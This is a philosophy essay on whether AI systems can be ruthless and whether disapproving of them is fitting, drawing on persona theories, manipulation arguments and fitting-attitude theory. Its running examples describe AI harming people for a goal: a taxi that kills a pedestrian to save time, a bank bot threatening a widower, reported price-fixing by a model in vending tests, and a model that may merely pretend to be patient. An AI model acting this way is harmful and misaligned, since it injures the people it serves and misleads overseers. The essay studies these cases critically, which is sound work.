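Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 thinking of a language model as playing a part. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to a chatbot that talks about its own consciousness, treating it as playing a character who discusses such things. We could likewise say that the bank's model plays a kind character and a callous one. Beckmann and Butlin note that this can seem to leave no individual to have the traits, only a model that is nothing like a person and characters too short-lived to count as individuals.

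A character in a play can be ruthless without anyone being to blame. Theatre is harmless because the actor knows what is pretence and keeps it on the stage. But the collector's threats reach a real widower. If an actor playing a murderer stabs a colleague with a real knife, we don't say that only the character did it. Likewise, a model that took people's money while playing a part would really be taking it.

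Marks and colleagues develop the idea differently in their persona selection model, in which later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users deal mainly with it. They think it can be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) similarly defend the possibility that such characters have minds, against the view that users merely project minds onto them.

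Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of the system's agency comes from the Assistant, and they mention Opus 4.6's price-fixing as a case where one might ask. Perhaps the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to achieve them. The Assistant's patience would then be a pretence, like Travis's careful driving in front of witnesses. Or perhaps the model is more like a simulation that contains the Assistant, with no aims beyond producing plausible text. Any trait would then belong to the Assistant, or to some other character the model has taken on.

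For the bank, much depends on whether the helper and the collector are the same character. If both are the Assistant following different orders, then the Assistant is the unprincipled clerk. If the debt instructions call up a different character, there are two agents again. This is partly an empirical question. Lu and colleagues (2026), whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, had three open models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each. In one model, 4 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters, and in the others 8 and 19. The main dimension ran from roles close to the trained Assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons. One could record the activations in the bank's two jobs and measure how far apart they are. Measurement alone can't establish how far apart they must be to count as different characters, but if the collector's activations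 are close to the helper's, it would be hard to maintain that the characters are different.

Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for a stable, recurring profile that can be interpreted as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They defend two new candidates, one combining the persona with the conversation and the other combining it with the model. The second is attractive for judgments of character because a persona that the same model adopts in thousands of conversations can have a lasting trait, and we can gather evidence about that trait with Li and Shirado's methods. It also explains why the vending tests are too narrow to support the claim that "Claude is ruthless". The tests are evidence about the character that particular versions of Claude adopt when told to do whatever it takes, which may or may not be the character that helps with homework.

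Attributing every lapse to a new persona would excuse the system too easily, because no persona would ever act out of character. A bad-tempered man could excuse his outbursts the same way. A persona should therefore count as separate only if it recurs without special prompting or has a distinct internal basis, as the "evil" persona seems to.

#### The whole product

The widower deals with the bank's collection service rather than a set of weights or a region of activation space. The service consists of a model, instructions, tools, records of earlier calls and perhaps a filter that blocks certain replies. It threatens people every day and will do so tomorrow, so its conduct is at least consistent, and it is what he would complain about. If traits belong to the whole service, the bereavement service is considerate and the collection service is ruthless, and they can share a model without contradiction.

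But a product can behave well or badly for reasons that have little to do with any will of its own. If the filter deletes every threat the model writes, customers get courteous letters from a system that keeps trying to frighten them. That service is safe to deal with, but it isn't kind, any more than a bully is kind while a teacher is watching. A product also keeps its name when its parts change. If the bank replaces the model overnight and the threats stop, the service has improved, but the old model hasn't become any kinder.

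Still, companies are the nearest precedent for such a system, and people judge a company's character even though its staff come and go. A collection service as a whole could meet the conditions for ruthlessness if it has a goal, a memory of its debtors and some representation of what its threats do to them. If the service only passes on the model's threats, the callousness belongs to the model's persona. If the service's instructions explicitly say to threaten the bereaved, some of the callousness belongs to whoever at the bank wrote those instructions.

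## Whether being designed by others excuses a machine

The debt collector threatens a widower because somebody at the bank told it to, and Tesber wants profit because somebody built it that way. Many people will think this excuses the machines. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) argues on this basis that robots are not fit to be held responsible, however sophisticated they become.

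Most arguments against responsible robots pick some capacity, such as consciousness or empathy, and deny that robots have it. But roboticists tend to reply that they can build it into the next generation, as Hakli and Mäkelä point out in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). So they grant every such capacity for the sake of argument. Their imaginary robot is conscious, has emotions and reflects critically on its values, and they think that it still wouldn't be responsible:

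1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, which means that it governs itself by goals and values of its own.
2. An agent is not autonomous if its actions are rooted in goals that it got through manipulation and cannot get rid of.
3. Engineering a robot's goals is manipulation of this kind.
4. So robots are not morally responsible.

Engineers call any machine "autonomous" if it can sense, learn and act without an operator, as in "autonomous vehicle", but the word has a different meaning here.

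### Beth, Ernie and Plum

The argument's idea of manipulation comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one of his cases, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has concluded, after years of reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours and, on reflection, approves of her new life. The two women now have the same values, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on how an agent got her values.

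Unlike Beth, whose values were erased by brainwashers, a new robot has no values to erase. But Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values that it cannot shed. Mele calls these values compelled, even though the devil did not override any earlier ones. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position.

Two other cases resemble engineering more closely. In one, by Mele, Diana can predict everything that will happen in her universe. She assembles a zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later, and he does it after careful thought. In the other, by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists program a man, Plum, at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which eventually leads him to kill someone. Plum does not act on an irresistible desire, and he can generally regulate what he does by moral reasons. In another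 version, the neuroscientists intervene when he is an adult. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in either version, and that it seems irrelevant whether the programming happens a few seconds before the killing or forty years before it.

Philosophers first used such cases to argue that nobody is responsible if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events allow only one future. If the programming excuses Plum because it determines what he does, any other cause that determines what someone does should excuse them too.

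Hakli and Mäkelä don't want to go that far. They accept that genes, upbringing and luck may determine people's characters, but say the kind of determination is what matters. Gudmunsen objects in the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* that this doesn't answer critics who see no relevant difference between designed agents and ordinary people. The objection seems right, especially because Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. A baby did not choose her aversion to pain and cannot get rid of it, and much of what she later wants develops from it. If evolution can compel values as a devil can, people aren't autonomous either, and anyone who says it can't needs to explain why.

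### Where the ruthlessness came from

Altehenger and colleagues first reply that the main proponents of manipulation cases are asking whether it would be unfair or undeserved to blame someone in a way that harms him. You can doubt that Plum deserves to suffer for the killing and still think him selfish. If Hakli and Mäkelä rely on the same intuition, their argument doesn't undermine attributability, which involves no claim about desert.

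This works for Plum but not for Beth, because she hasn't done anything wrong and nobody proposes to punish her. We are bothered that her love of long hours doesn't seem to be her own. That worry concerns attributability, because an act can't show much about an agent if the values behind it aren't the agent's own.

If Travis is ruthless because he had a terrible childhood, or because evil neuroscientists manipulated him, it may be unfair to sanction him. But to find out whether he is ruthless, we only need to know what he cared about when he reached the lane, not whether he had any control over how he came to be that way. Altehenger and colleagues say the same about Tesber, even though engineers programmed it.

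They also remark that machines, like people, start with some desires and learn others. If inborn desires don't stop people from becoming responsible, built-in desires shouldn't stop machines. Hakli and Mäkelä had anticipated this argument, noting that a machine that learns by reinforcement can't learn anything until something counts as a reward, and that what its engineers choose as the reward will shape everything it learns.

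Tesber is a poor example for the remark about learning, because it has mostly learned how to make money, a goal it presumably had from the start. Language models are better examples. The researchers who trained a model to write insecure code also caused it to become hostile without choosing that result, much as parents can cause a child's bad temper without wanting to.

### A person made callous overnight

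Altehenger and colleagues mention the evil neuroscientists only in passing. To test their reply, suppose that Ingrid owns a garage and has always repaired the brakes of customers who couldn't pay until the end of the month. One night, a neuroscientist secretly alters her brain, and she wakes up with no concern for anyone she can't make money from. An hour later, she sends a man away because he can't afford a brake repair, though she knows his brakes will fail.

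Ingrid's act is ruthless because she wants money, knows what will probably happen to the man and doesn't care. But her husband, who remembers what she was like yesterday, would rightly conclude that something had happened to her, not that he had married a ruthless woman.

Ten years later, she owns six garages, and she got them by doing this sort of thing. She has dropped the friends who objected, found others who admire her, and taught her son that pity is bad for business. If her husband still insisted that the real Ingrid was kind, people would think he was in denial. They might feel sorry for her if they learned about the operation, but they would probably still call her ruthless.

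Pereboom seems to be right that the length of time is irrelevant in itself. If Ingrid had spent the ten years in a coma and sent the man away an hour after waking, we would be just as reluctant to call her ruthless as in the original story. The difference is that, when she lives through those ten years awake, she has many chances to regret her callousness and doesn't, and it comes to fit almost everything else about her. After only an hour, it still conflicts with the friendships and promises she made when she was kind.

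We hesitate at first to call the callousness Ingrid's own, partly because an hour is too short to tell whether the change will last. But we would probably still hesitate if the neuroscientist assured us that it was permanent.

A more thorough neuroscientist could do what the dean's brainwashers did and remove everything in Ingrid that conflicts with her callousness, so that she approves of it as soon as she wakes up. Philosophers disagree about cases like this. *Artificial Moral Agency* quotes Harry Frankfurt's view that people are responsible for actions to the extent that they identify with the "springs" of those actions, however they came to do so. On that view, Ingrid is responsible for her callous actions from the time she wakes up.

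Other philosophers think history matters. John Martin Fischer requires that the psychological mechanism behind an act be the agent's own, and he says it isn't if somebody installed it by bypassing the agent, for example through brainwashing. Mele's condition is stricter in one way, because it implies that if Ingrid can never shed her callousness, it is never authentically hers, even after ten years of enjoying it.

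Mele's condition is an account of autonomy, and it would be hard to believe as an account of character. One can agree that Ingrid doesn't govern herself and still think that she is callous. Whether she deserves punishment may also depend on how she became callous. That history makes us doubt that she is callous, but mainly in the first days, when so much of the earlier Ingrid is still there.

### Machines with no earlier character

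Tesber had no earlier character for its engineers to override, and Fischer thinks this kind of difference matters. He denies that Plum is responsible when the neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult, but thinks Plum can be responsible when they program him at the start, because the mechanisms they give him are then his. So even a philosopher who cares about history could regard Tesber's desire for profit as its own, if Tesber has desires at all. Mele himself says that compatibilists, who think responsibility is possible in a deterministic universe, should see no significant difference between Ernie's zygote and an ordinary one.

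A machine that engineers retrain is more like Ingrid. Suppose engineers train the bank's considerate helper further overnight, and by morning it is threatening customers. If Beckmann and Butlin are right that a change of model creates a new mind, the training may have replaced the helper instead of corrupting it. The new model would then not be a victim, and we would have no reason to wait ten years before calling it callous.

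*Artificial Moral Agency* uses work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias to argue that an agent is autonomous over an action only if the action's causal source is not something another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor whose connection with the action holds most reliably when circumstances change. This condition counts against most designed machines. Tesber's engineers chose its goal, and that choice may well be the causal source of what it did in the lane. People usually meet the condition because evolution is not an agent, and a machine produced by artificial evolution might meet it too. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, is more optimistic about design and argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory, though some theories constrain the design more than others.

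Suppose two taxis have profit as their only goal. An engineer wrote the goal into one, while the other got it through artificial evolution. Both run over a man to save time. The causal-source condition may imply that only the evolved taxi is autonomous. That may be right, but it would be very strange to conclude that only the evolved taxi is ruthless.

### Companies

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that being designed by others excuses machines but not companies, even though founders design companies to make money.

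Courtenage distinguishes between limiting what people can do and controlling what they want. Suppose X secretly arranges things so that Y can only do things that hurt Z. Y may still be responsible, since hurting Z may be what Y really wants. But if X implants the beliefs and desires that lead Y to hurt Z, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like implanting desires. People build a machine to achieve some goal, and they can only be sure of achieving it if the design controls how the machine chooses. Making some of its choices random doesn't free it from that control, because the randomness is part of the design. Neither does letting it rewrite its own code, because it would judge any change by standards that came from the original design.

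A company's will, by contrast, depends partly on the wills of its members, whom the founders did not design. A board might adopt environmental goals because its members believe in them. The founders' influence is therefore only partial, and Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent. A machine's users and developers are not parts of it.

The claim about total manipulation is hard to accept. Ingrid's neuroscientist left most of her mind alone, so by this standard she would have no excuse even in the first hour. Hakli and Mäkelä also draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the role of a group's members. They think it is unfair to hold groups responsible in their own right, because the members supply the group's purposes and control what it does.

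Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot that has the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and has to learn how from happy people. He doesn't say how weak the design must be. Language models may not qualify. Their developers did not write most of the text that shaped them, but usually go on to train them towards a fairly specific character.

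Courtenage's argument about control gives us little reason to judge the character of companies and machines differently. If a chemicals company poisons a river to save money, we call it ruthless because the damage counted for so little in its decision. We make that judgment without first checking how much freedom the company's founders gave its board.

### The people who made the machine

Calling Tesber ruthless shouldn't excuse its makers, since Tesber and its makers can both be blameworthy. If a crime boss brings up his nephew to be a killer, the boss doesn't become less guilty as the nephew becomes more ruthless. Whether blaming machines leads people to excuse their makers in practice is a separate question.

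Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that people can be responsible even for harm they did not foresee. On her account, using an autonomous system is a form of delegation, and the harm is attributable to the people who decided to delegate, including the user and those who designed and approved the system. This means that the harm gives others a basis for judging them morally, even if they had no control over the system at the time. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, left moral values out of their risk assessment, or had a purpose that did not justify the risk.

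In one of her examples, a lifting robot in a care home wrenches a resident's shoulders after he expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running noisily outside. The robot isn't ruthless, and its developers had worked with physical therapists to make it safe. Tesber's makers are much more to blame, because they gave it a desire for profit and nothing to restrain it.

Tesber's ruthlessness is therefore evidence against its designers. It suggests that they didn't care about people in the road, or at least didn't think about them. The evidence would be weaker if the ruthlessness had been an unexpected result of training for something else, though selling the taxi after discovering the problem would be damning.

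People can also show their own character by the kind of agent they try to make. According to *Artificial Moral Agency*, the philosopher Chomanski thinks it would be manipulative to program artificial people to find their deepest fulfilment in serving us, because the programmers would be deciding what lives those people will want.

But the makers of a ruthless machine need not be ruthless. An engineer who knew that the taxi would kill somebody, hated the idea and kept quiet to protect her job was cowardly. If her manager also knew and didn't care, he was as ruthless as the taxi.

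## When disapproval is fitting

Even if the taxi is as ruthless as the manager, it may not be fitting to disapprove of both, because something can be terrible without being a proper target of disapproval. A volcano may be deadly, but it would be silly to disapprove of it. Altehenger and colleagues think ruthlessness differs from deadliness because it is not a morally neutral property. On their view, disapproval of ruthless conduct is fitting wherever the ruthlessness came from. Whether they are right about machines depends on what disapproval is and on what it takes for any attitude to fit its object.

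### Funny jokes and dangerous dogs

Amusement is fitting if the joke is funny, and fear is fitting if the dog is dangerous. In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion fits from whether it would be right to feel it. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms gives the example of a cutting joke about your friend. Even if a good friend would be angry instead of amused, it would be a moralistic fallacy to conclude that the joke isn't funny. Similarly, if you have to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound, it would be better for him if you felt no disgust, but the wound is still disgusting.

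An attitude's usefulness is also separate from whether it is fitting. If you laugh sincerely at your boss's joke and later realise it was weak, you can be glad you laughed, because it pleased him, and still think your amusement was a mistake.

People can easily confuse whether disapproving of a machine is useful with whether the machine merits it. If disapproving of chatbots made people more careful with their bank details, that would be a reason to encourage disapproval, but not evidence that any chatbot merited it. If it distracted people from the companies that make chatbots, that would be a reason to stop, but the chatbots might still have behaved badly. Altehenger and colleagues distinguish blame that is justified overall from blame that nothing counts against. Blaming an innocent target could be justified overall if it did enough good, but the target's innocence would still count against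 it, just as the fact that a joke isn't funny counts against being amused by it.

*The Good Fit* (Yao 2023) argues that many moral assessments of emotions are not fallacious. Disapproval needs some care here because it is itself a moral attitude, so whether a lie was wrong bears directly on whether disapproval of it fits. But it is irrelevant to fit whether disapproving would itself be wrong, perhaps because you promised the liar's mother to think well of him.

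An attitude can also fit in kind but not in strength. Wasps sting, so a little fear of them is fitting, but terror usually isn't. If someone disapproved as strongly of a clerk who took a pencil home as she did of Travis, she would be right that the clerk did something wrong, but her disapproval would be far too strong.

#### Who decides what is dangerous

D'Arms thinks fitting fear is more complicated than fear that matches the facts about danger, because to think something dangerous is to think that it merits fear. You can choke on a cherry, but we don't call cherries dangerous, because the harm is too unlikely. An alien without emotions could know the size and probability of every harm and still not see why we draw a line at some point and call everything beyond it dangerous. People who agree about how often children get concussion from heading footballs can still disagree about whether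 heading is dangerous, because they disagree about whether to fear it.

Disapproval may work the same way. Two engineers could agree about everything Tesber represents, wants and does, and still disagree about whether to disapprove of it. Neither further tests on the taxi nor a survey of what people feel would settle their dispute. D'Arms mentions a teenager who is convinced there is nothing wrong with being gay but still feels ashamed of it because his family condemns it. He knows his shame doesn't fit. Likewise, someone might feel a flash of disapproval towards her vacuum cleaner and know it is misplaced. Someone else might feel nothing about Tesber but accept that disapproval would be fitting.

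Pál Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, rejects the idea that an emotion is fitting when it represents its object accurately. He thinks emotions are ways of engaging with things and express what we care about, so whether an emotion is fitting depends on the person who has it. This view is more attractive for grief than for disapproval. A death that merits grief from a widow may not merit it from a stranger. But if the manager who sold the taxi said that disapproving of Tesber wasn't fitting for him because he didn't care about people in the road either, he would only give us another reason to disapprove of him.

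### What makes disapproval correct or mistaken

We learn nothing about disgust from hearing that it fits whatever is disgusting. D'Arms makes this complaint about some psychological theories of emotion, and it would apply equally to the claim that disapproval fits whatever merits disapproval. A more informative proposal is that disapproval of conduct fits if three things are true:

- An agent did it.
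- The agent did it because it wanted something bad, or because it gave too little weight to something that matters morally.
- What it disregarded really does matter that much, or what it wanted really is that bad.

Disapproval can be mistaken in any of these ways. If you disapprove of Abegail for stepping on your foot, you have overlooked that she was pushed, so nothing she did as an agent caused your pain. If you disapprove of a colleague for ignoring you in the corridor, but she had lost her contact lenses, you were right that she walked past but wrong about why. If a widow laughs in public a month after the funeral, her neighbours may be right that she gives little weight to the rules of mourning, but their disapproval is still mistaken if those rules don't matter.

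On this proposal, disapproval can be fitting even if its target never hears about it or can't feel bad about it. That seems right, since it can be fitting to disapprove of a callous slave trader who died two centuries ago. An emotion generally doesn't have to affect its object to be fitting, as with fear of an avalanche.

Tesber seems to meet these conditions if the argument about desire succeeds. It drove over the man because it gave no weight to his life, which mattered. An opponent could still object that the proposal leaves something out, perhaps because she has a different attitude in mind.

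#### Resentment

If your brother borrows money from you and lies about why he needs it, you will probably resent it. A stranger who hears the story can disapprove of your brother without resenting him. Resentment usually involves a demand that the wrongdoer recognise what he did and take it seriously, so it makes sense to ask whether he can understand the demand. Disapproval need not involve a demand, which is why you can disapprove of the emperor Nero without asking anything of him.

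Being wronged may make disapproval easier to feel, but doesn't make it more accurate. The dead man's sister can disapprove of Tesber for the same reason as someone who reads about it in a newspaper.

#### Disdain

We disdain people for what they are like, but disapprove of what they did. You might disdain a snob who has never had the chance to act on their snobbery, or disapprove of one mean remark by a generous friend without thinking less of her overall.

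On Shoemaker's account, a machine with no access to reasons against its conduct might merit disdain but not disapproval. Whether this applies to Tesber depends on what "access" means. Tesber had the relevant information, because it detected the man and inferred what driving on would involve. But it could not treat his death as a reason to stop, at least until someone changed its goals, so it had no access if access requires that ability.

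The second meaning has a strange result when we apply it to people. One landlord evicts a family even though their tears move him slightly, and another evicts a family because tears have never moved him. If disapproval is fitting only when a reason can move its target, it may fit the first landlord but not the second, who would escape it because he is too ruthless.

Shoemaker could accept this and say that the worse landlord merits disdain. He may be right about how people use the word "disapproval". But we would still have a negative attitude to what the landlord did, because of what it showed about him, and we need a name for that attitude.

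#### Finding fault with a tool

A leaking kettle is a bad kettle, because kettles are for holding water. Tesber isn't defective in this way as a machine for making money, since it does what its designers wanted with great skill. It is arguably defective as a taxi, because taxis are supposed to get people about safely. But so is an ordinary taxi whose worn brake fails on a hill, killing a pedestrian, and repairing that brake might be just as urgent as reprogramming Tesber. Tesber's case seems different because the vehicle detected the pedestrian and found that he wasn't worth stopping for.

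### Whether such judgments only grade

An opponent could accept that difference and still call the judgment about Tesber just a more detailed grade. We grade apples for sweetness and guard dogs for fierceness without disapproving of sour apples or timid dogs. Perhaps "ruthless" means that the taxi gets low marks for safety because of how it makes decisions rather than how it brakes.

David Hume faced a related problem in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He thought that people are virtuous largely because their qualities are useful, which might seem to imply that a well-built house is virtuous too. Hume denied this because useful objects and useful people arouse quite different sentiments. They do, but that doesn't show which sentiments are correct. It would be a mistake to feel moral esteem for a house, because a house doesn't shelter people out of care for them. If Tesber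 has desires, this explanation doesn't apply to it.

In 1961, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart distinguished blame from dispraise, the opposite of the kind of praise we give good apples. You can dispraise a pupil's slowness at arithmetic without suggesting he could help it. Smart thought ordinary blame often relies on confused ideas about free will, and that people would do better to grade one another dispassionately. On his view, calling Tesber ruthless could be accurate, but only as dispraise.

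Wolf's complaint that it is superficial to trace an act to someone's "real self" supports a similar view of Tesber. Neil Levy argues in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005) that an agent can be bad without being blameworthy. On this view, a bad upbringing might excuse a man from blame without making him any less bad.

Levy's distinction threatens the argument about Tesber less than it may seem to. If he reserves "blameworthy" for agents who are at fault for being as they are, Altehenger and colleagues can accept his usage and still claim that Tesber is ruthless. But if calling Tesber ruthless is as superficial as grading an apple, they also lose the claim that disapproval of Tesber is fitting, since disapproving of an apple is always a mistake.

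#### Watson's reply

Watson replied to Wolf that assessing where people stand on questions of value isn't superficial. Suppose you discover that an old friend would betray you for a few hundred pounds. Even if you knew all about his miserable childhood, you wouldn't think the discovery superficial. His readiness to betray you belongs to him in a way that the shape of his nose doesn't, because it is part of what he aims at and what he is willing to sacrifice for it.

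This reply works well for people, but less clearly for Tesber. Having a goal may not be enough for taking a stand. Watson was describing people who adopt their ends, and Tesber has never assessed whether profit is worth a man's life. A machine that compared several goals and chose profit would be a better example.

But people often take a stand on a question without having considered it. Travis probably hasn't thought about what his profits are worth either. We know where he stands because he gave the man's life no weight when it got in his way. If that is enough to show that Travis has taken a stand, it is hard to see why Tesber would need to reflect before taking one.

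#### Hieronymi's reply

In "The Force and Fairness of Blame" (2004), Pamela Hieronymi asks why blame has a force that mere description lacks, and whether that force can make it unfair to blame people who couldn't help what they are like. She argues that the force comes from what the blamer judges to be true, that someone has shown ill will or a lack of regard. If you hear that your sister missed your wedding because she couldn't be bothered to come, the news is serious in itself, without any added anger or punishment.

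Hieronymi infers that complaints about unfairness are mostly misplaced. It can be unfair to punish someone for a trait he couldn't avoid. But if the evidence shows that your sister couldn't be bothered, it isn't unfair of you to believe it, even if your parents made her that way. This part of her reply applies easily to machines. Tesber had no control over the goals its designers gave it, but that is no reason to doubt that it gave the man's life no weight.

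The part about force doesn't carry over as well, because it depends on how much we care about the target's regard for us. If you learned that a neighbour of twenty years valued your life less than his own convenience, you would mind very much, even if he was too timid ever to act on it. If you learned the same about a self-driving taxi in a city you will never visit, you would probably worry about the people who live there, but you wouldn't feel slighted.

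Still, the taxi's indifference seems to matter once it has acted. If we told the dead man's sister that the brakes had failed, then corrected ourselves and said that the taxi had detected her brother and calculated that he wasn't worth the delay, she would probably find that worse. Perhaps she would be thinking of the people who built the taxi. It is hard to be sure, because real cases always involve such people. But we at least wouldn't expect this reaction if she had merely learned that the taxi deserved a lower grade.

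So disapproval of Tesber might be fitting but have less force than disapproval of a person. It would still be more than grading, just as a historian's disapproval of Nero is more than grading even though it has less force than it would have had for someone at his court.

### The objective attitude

In Strawson's objective attitude, we regard people as problems to manage. We take it towards young children and others we exempt, and occasionally towards normal people whose company has worn us out. You can fight someone you regard this way, but you can't quarrel with them, because quarrelling involves expecting them to see your point. The attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness.

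Strawson grouped moral disapprobation with resentment, as one of the attitudes in which we demand goodwill from people and withdraw some of our own when they fail to show it. If that is the only kind of disapproval, we can't disapprove of someone while taking a completely objective attitude toward them. But a psychiatrist who has given up arguing with a violent patient, and no longer makes demands of him, can still think, correctly, that he acted callously.

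#### Tollon on the three senses

The philosopher Fabio Tollon argues that the objective attitude is the right one to take toward current AI systems. He imagines a self-driving car that injures someone in the street. The bystanders are angry with the driver until they find out that there isn't one. Tollon thinks this leaves their anger without a fitting target, because the car itself is exempt from responsibility in all three senses.

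Tollon holds that, in the attributability sense of responsibility, an act reflects an agent's character only if it expresses what the agent cares about. He notes that we don't disdain a normally considerate partner who snaps at us during a bad week at work, because the outburst doesn't show what the partner stands for. Tollon thinks machines don't care about anything, and that if they stand for any values, those values come from the people who design and deploy them. On his view, disdain for an AI system is therefore misplaced.

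If caring consists in having certain desires, we need a reason to think machines can't have those desires, and pointing to their designers doesn't provide one. The model that became hostile after learning to write insecure code expressed an attitude that nobody had meant to give it. Tesber also differs from a car that won't start, which has no representation of you or your journey and so can't be ignoring either. The same is true of a worn brake, but Tesber detects a man and works out that running him over will save time.

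Tollon thinks answerability requires a judgment that we could assess as good or bad, and he finds none in AI systems. Engineers may be able to explain how a medical system arrived at a diagnosis, but that explanation only describes what happened inside the system. A justification has to appeal to standards outside it, and he thinks AI systems can't offer one. He allows that they might give simpler answers, as when a streaming service shows which of your past choices led to a film recommendation. Such answers might satisfy people psychologically, but he worries that companies would use them to gloss over ethical problems.

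Many AI systems now produce justifications in fluent English, so arguing that they lack justifications is no longer very convincing. Tollon could reply that fluent justifications are weak evidence of judgment, but his case would then depend on what happens inside particular systems, which may differ from one to another.

Tollon's argument about accountability is the most convincing. Suppose your phone shows an error just as you are ordering running shoes, and you miss a special offer. You may well be angry. Tollon accepts that your anger could be fitting in one sense, because the phone did frustrate your goal. But anger at an agent also involves wanting to get back at it, which makes no sense with a phone. He thinks this sort of anger is fitting only if the target has failed to give proper weight to someone's interests, and that current AI systems can't weigh interests at all. They also can't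 take up the perspective of those they harm, so they can't appreciate a complaint.

The claim about weighing interests is too quick, because the lender that counted applicants' losses but gave them less weight in Southside seems to weigh interests, at least in some sense. The claim about perspective is much better and gives us a good reason not to resent Tesber. But psychopaths, as Tollon describes them, can't take up their victims' perspective either, and he accepts that they can merit disdain for their character even though they are exempt from accountability. So his best argument leaves open whether a machine can merit disdain or disapproval. To rule out both, he has to rely on the claim that machines don't care about anything.

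#### Tigard and the practice of holding responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Daniel Tigard (2021) uses the same three senses of responsibility but is more willing to include machines. He sets out to show how people might hold AI systems responsible, and focuses more on how people treat and live alongside the systems than on what the systems are like inside. For example, he discusses using sanctions to influence a system's behavior and whether a system could develop morally by learning. He acknowledges that holding machines responsible in these ways falls well short of how we hold one another responsible.

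On one view, whether someone is responsible is a fact we try to discover before we respond to them. On another, being responsible depends on our practices of holding people responsible. Tigard draws on both views but gives priority to the practices. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he replies to a critic, Champagne, that he doesn't think AI systems are enough like us to be responsible in the ways that people are. He finds responsibility mainly in the human community, which now includes artificial agents.

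A practice can be worth having even if the attitudes it encourages aren't fitting. Tigard mentions a feature that Google added to its voice assistant to encourage users to say "please". The feature may teach children good manners, but that wouldn't show that the assistant merits consideration. Similarly, correcting an AI system might improve its behaviour whether or not disapproving of it is fitting.

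Tigard might object that this assumes a standard of fit independent of our practices. But he can give practices priority without thinking that every practice is correct. Medieval European courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, and it would be odd to conclude that the pigs were murderers because the community held them responsible. D'Arms's account of danger suggests a more moderate view. We may not be able to say what danger is without mentioning fear, but someone terrified of cherries is still making a mistake. Likewise, our responses might help determine what responsibility is, and we could still respond wrongly.

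Tollon and Tigard therefore disagree less than they seem to. Altehenger and colleagues cite Tigard for the view that talk of a machine's indifference is only metaphorical. If that reading is correct, Tigard and Tollon both doubt that a machine can literally fail to care about anyone, and they differ mainly over how people may usefully respond. One could accept most of Tigard's proposals and still think that disapproving of Tesber is as misplaced as disapproving of a volcano.

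### Three readings of "that system is ruthless"

Whether it is correct to call an AI system ruthless depends on what the speaker means. If she means it literally, as a moral criticism, she is right if the system is an agent that pursues a goal, represents the harm it does in pursuing that goal, and is not restrained by that harm. Her disapproval of a particular act is then fitting if the act came from that lack of restraint.

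Another speaker who calls a system ruthless might only be rating how relentless it is. He would be right if the system is very relentless, whatever the reason. Whether that is good or bad depends on the job, so he might want a spam filter to be ruthless.

A third possible reading treats these judgements as part of a pretence. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argue that people treat social robots as depictions of social agents, much as a puppet depicts a character. A child who calls the crocodile in a puppet show wicked is judging the character, not the painted wood. If the crocodile has eaten the sausages and beaten the policeman, she is right, and it would be wrong to call him gentle. On this pretence reading, "that system is ruthless" is correct if the character the system depicts is ruthless. Disapproval can fit that character as it fits Iago, even though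 Iago is fictional and has never harmed anybody.

Suppose a brake fails and a car hits a cyclist. Read literally, "ruthless" is false of the brake, because the brake has no goals and doesn't represent the cyclist. Grading the brake gives a true judgment, but the right word is "defective", since the brake isn't relentless at anything. The driver might shout that the brake has always hated him, and for a moment he is pretending, but the brake doesn't depict a character that could make what he says right or wrong.

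A chess program that never eases up deserves the grade "ruthless", but it isn't literally ruthless, because its opponent loses only a game. Suppose the program comes with two animated opponents who play identical moves, a sneering baron and a kindly grandmother who apologises for taking your queen. In the pretence, the baron is ruthless and the grandmother isn't, but the program gets the same grade in both cases.

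The taxi is the most useful test. Suppose Tesber's designers have given it a warm voice and the name Sunny, and Sunny asks passengers about their day and reminds them to take their umbrellas. As a depiction, Sunny is kind. But while Sunny is chatting kindly with a passenger, the taxi runs a man over to save time. Someone who learned about this and called the taxi ruthless would be describing what determines how the taxi acts, not the character its designers gave it.

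Grading doesn't capture her criticism either. Tesber pursues profit relentlessly, but so might a taxi that worked all night, knew every shortcut and always stopped for people in the road. The two could get the same grade for relentlessness. A grade for safety would raise the same problem as the taxi with the worn brake.

| | Moral criticism | Grading | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty brake | False, because it has no goals | "Defective" is correct, but "ruthless" isn't | Nothing to be right about, because the brake depicts nobody |
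| Chess program | False, because losing a game isn't a relevant harm | Correct if it never eases up | Depends on the character, so true of the baron and false of the grandmother |
| Taxi | Correct if it has desires and the man's death carries no weight with it | Correct about its pursuit of profit, but leaves out the man | False if it depicts the kindly Sunny |

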